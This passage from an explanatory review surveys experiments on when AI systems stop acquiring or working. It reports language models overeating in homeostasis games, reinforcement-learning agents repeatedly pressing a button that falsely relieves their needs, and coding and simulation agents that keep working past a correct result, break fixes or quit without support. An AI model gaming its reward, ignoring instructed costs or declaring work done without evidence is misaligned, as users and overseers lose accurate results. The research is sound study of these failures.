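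The most extreme case was a run by GPT-4o mini. It began to overeat for the second quantity at step 8. At step 31 it ate 15 units, and it then ate five more units at each step than at the last, with only a few interruptions. At step 99 it ate 325 units, and the level reached 10,984 above the target. That step earned 325 points for eating and lost 109,840 for the excess. In the published excerpt from this run, the first quantity stayed within 10 units of its target.

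In another run, GPT-4o mini started to correct a mistake and then repeated it. By step 62 it had let one quantity rise to 48 above its target. It then ate almost nothing until the excess had fallen to 31, which was the right response. At step 67 it began eating five units at nearly every step, and it finished 131 above the target. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a blog post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, reports that models usually do not recover once this behaviour starts.

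The models also had trouble in a game with no upper limit. They could add up to 10 units per step to two stores, and each further unit in a store added fewer points. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first store from step 11 and ended with 1,076 units there and 154 in the other. By the game's logarithmic formula, its last 10 units added about 0.9 points, while putting them in the other store would have added about 6.3. A hint about balancing the two stores improved performance but did not prevent every failure.

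These results reveal little about satiation inside a network, because the researchers put the level in the prompt and the models only had to read it. The researchers identified the failures by hand and published selected excerpts without aggregate scores, so the paper does not establish how often each failure happened. The prompt also included the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have encouraged the models to take more.

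Both models are now outdated, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not add newer ones when they revised the paper in February 2026. Nobody appears to have published results from the same test on the leading models of 2026, which might pass it easily.

### Why did the models keep eating?

One explanation is that the models copied their own earlier moves, which make up much of the prompt after dozens of steps. The sequence 15, 20, 25, 30 is easy to continue. Copying can also make a model take too little. In a harvesting game, GPT-4o mini repeated the pattern 2, 3, 4 from step 34 to the end, even after the food supply had reached its maximum.

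Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training gives models a general tendency to maximise, which takes over when they are uncertain. But such a tendency should also have caused runaway eating when there was only one quantity.

A third possibility is that the models handle several goals poorly. Training may simply add the scores for different goals, and a system can often get a high total by pursuing one goal and neglecting the rest. This would explain why the trouble started with the second quantity. However, overeating in this game would lower even a simple total, because each excess unit adds one point once and then subtracts 10 points at every step.

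The researchers also suggest that long, repetitive tasks might gradually shift a model's activations towards erratic behaviour. They compare this to stress or boredom in people but advise caution about the comparison.

Nobody has tested these explanations against each other in this game. Copying fits the accelerating run best, although it does not explain how the overeating began or why it was mostly absent from the one-quantity game. Researchers could test the copying explanation by deleting the model's past moves from the prompt, since the rules and the current level are enough to play well. If copying is the cause, the runaway eating should stop.

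### A button that relieves every need

Designers can instead build needs into a system and reward it for relieving them. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) did this with small agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. In the main task, an agent in a grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It received up to one point for reaching the goal, with less for taking longer.

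Each agent also had needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew slightly at each step up to a maximum of 1, and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. Metoyer defined the agent's drive as the sum of the squares of the three needs, and rewarded the agent whenever the drive fell.

For some agents, Metoyer turned an otherwise useless action into a button that reset all three needs to zero. These agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 when the button did nothing. In a second task, finding a ball behind a locked door, agents with the working button learned in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 when it did nothing.

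In the main task, the agents typically pressed the button on 6 to 27 percent of steps, depending on the settings, compared with 14 percent for an agent choosing at random. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats, by contrast, pressed a lever for brain stimulation until they starved. Most of the agents' other behaviour also stayed close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Their needs stayed low throughout, although they had not learned the task.

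### The most that relief can pay

It might seem that the agents ignored the goal because the button paid better. Metoyer proves that it could not. If *D*₀ is the drive at the start and *D*ₜ is the drive after *t* steps, the rewards for relief over an episode of *T* steps add up to

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*(*T*−1) − *D*(*T*)) = *D*₀ − *D*(*T*)

All the terms in between cancel out. The drive cannot fall below zero, so the total cannot exceed *D*₀, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Pressing the button repeatedly does not raise this limit, because a need has to grow before the agent can relieve it again, and its growth subtracts as much reward as the later relief adds. Giving less weight to later rewards does not raise the limit either.

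An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn at most 0.75. One that takes a typical shortest route of 17 steps earns 1 − 0.9 × 17/640, or about 0.98, for the goal alone. Its needs may grow on the way, so Metoyer also calculated the total reward on 200 layouts of each task. With the button available, the best route to the goal that Metoyer found used the button once or twice before reaching the goal and earned at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained agents earned only about 0.7 in the main task.

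The reward therefore favoured solving the task, but the agents failed to learn to solve it. Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already met their needs too well. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which should keep its needs low and collect most of the available relief. It rarely reaches the goal, so frequent small changes in relief may obscure the reward for getting there. Metoyer has not tested this explanation. Other settings of the learning algorithm might also change the result, especially how strongly it encourages random behaviour.

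In one configuration of the main task, 11 of 20 agents learned it from the goal reward alone. All 20 learned it when they also had needs but no working button, and only one did when the button worked, so the needs themselves were not the problem. The benefit of having needs seems to have come from rewarding agents once for useful steps such as picking up the key. Agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly.

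### Charging for false relief

Metoyer then made the agents pay for each press, using the same configuration:

| Cost per press | Agents that learned the task | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer wrongly predicted that a penalty of 0.1 per button press would be too low to restore learning. In a simplified version of the task, it is best to stop pressing the button once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, so a penalty of 0.1 is well above the benefit of pressing it.

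Agents could also find poor ways to relieve their needs without the button. When the needs grew quickly, many agents in the main task repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, including 18 of 20 at one growth rate. This relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum, and it earned far less than solving the task. In the second task, this behavior appeared early in training and then almost disappeared.

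An animal's brain checks early signals of relief against later ones from the gut, but Metoyer's agents had only one record of each need, and pressing the button overwrote it. The needs grew back at the same rate whether the relief was real or false. Metoyer did not test a second sensor that the button could not reset, which would imitate the gut more closely than a penalty for each press.

The experiments show that limiting the total reward from a satisfaction signal is not enough to make it safe to learn from. They used one learning algorithm in two tiny worlds, so they cannot tell us how often larger systems would fail in this way.

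### Agents that keep working

AI agents that write software or analyse data usually combine a language model with a program that carries out the actions the model requests. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed how 17 such programs determine when to stop. Some stop when the model's output contains no tool request, and others stop when the program's record of the task meets a condition. A step limit can also end the work, but reaching it is not evidence that the task is complete.

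In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how long coding agents keep working after fixing a fault. They saved every version of the code and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each one. The table gives median results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems.

| Model | Step of first correct fix | Further steps | Share of the run after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
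| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |

The agents could not see the hidden tests and did not know that their fix was correct, so the extra steps may not show a failure to stop at enough. The agents had enough code but perhaps not enough evidence that it worked. Across the settings that Cim and colleagues analysed, agents spent 48 to 63 percent of the extra steps on checks such as running other tests. But in 1 to 8 percent of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent kept working, broke the fix and finished with a wrong one.

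Agents sometimes continue after feedback shows that they have succeeded. In *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026), language models adjusted the settings of physics simulations in up to 10 trials. After each trial, the model received feedback on whether the result was accurate enough and how much computing it had used so far. Experts who read the logs found cases where a model met the accuracy requirement early but kept looking for a better setting, despite instructions that every trial added to the total computing used.

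Cao and colleagues classify this as a misunderstanding of the instructions, which is plausible because the prompt also asked for the "optimal parameter". They give examples but do not report how often it happened. The models included GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have surpassed.

### Agents that quit early

The same benchmark includes a case that resembles false satiety. A model running a heat-flow simulation stopped after its first trial because the reported error was zero. But its settings were so loose that the simulation ran for only one iteration, and the model did not detect this warning sign.

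In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested early stopping more systematically by starting agents partway through simple data tasks and planting faults, such as a missing part of the answer or a tool error disguised as a success. With an ordinary controller, the agents stopped without adequate support in 40 of the 66 runs that began with incomplete work.

Liu then added a separate program that accepted an answer as complete only if it could trace every required claim to recorded evidence and recalculate the result. Unsupported stops fell to 0 of 66. Including runs that began with complete work, the agents finished properly in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 under the ordinary controller. The checks required more computation.

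The checker controls stopping from outside, like the locked kitchens and measured meals that carers use in Prader–Willi syndrome. It does not make the model better at detecting when it has done enough. Liu used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and chose the faults deliberately, so 40 in 66 is not an estimate of how often agents stop too early in ordinary use.

Newer models also quit early on long tasks. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the raw data from 20 biology studies and asked them to reproduce the analyses. Attempts took an average of 6.8 hours. Stopping too early and the opposite problem, repeatedly retrying a failed step, were each about twice as common in the lowest-scoring attempts as in all attempts. Among the 65 highest-scoring attempts, one stopped early and none got stuck retrying.

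The link between early stopping and low scores is partly automatic, because an agent that stops before writing a required file gets no credit for that file. The "premature" label also covers agents that ran out of time, not just those that decided the work was done.

### Built-in needs and needs that training might produce

The designer of Metoyer's agents chose their needs, the actions that relieved them and the reward for relief. Yoshida and colleagues describe other agents of this kind, including simulated bodies that learned to move to reach food without being rewarded for movement itself. Such agents learn how to meet needs that a designer gave them. If the reward formula penalises excess, an agent that stops at the set point has learned what its designer specified.

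Satiation could also emerge from training without anyone designing it. The network would have to develop an internal variable that changes as it collects something and reduces further collecting. None of the experiments on language models shows this. Nobody had built the models in *BioBlue* to regulate a body, so their success with one quantity suggests that ordinary training can teach a model to keep a displayed number in range. But the researchers supplied the number, the target and the penalties. The studies of working agents recorded only behaviour and did not look for an internal measure of how much the agent had done.

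The remaining-length signals in language models emerged from training, but they do not measure anything the model has acquired. The evidence so far is therefore only for satiation that designers built in, not for a trained network that developed its own way to stop acquiring. Few researchers seem to have looked for such a network, so the lack of evidence is only weak reason to think none exists.

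A direct test would be to train an agent to gather a resource that becomes harmful in excess, without showing it the total or building in a need. Researchers could then search the network for a running total and change it without changing the amount the agent actually holds. If raising the internal total made the agent stop early, and lowering it made the agent gather past the safe level, training would have produced a satiation signal.
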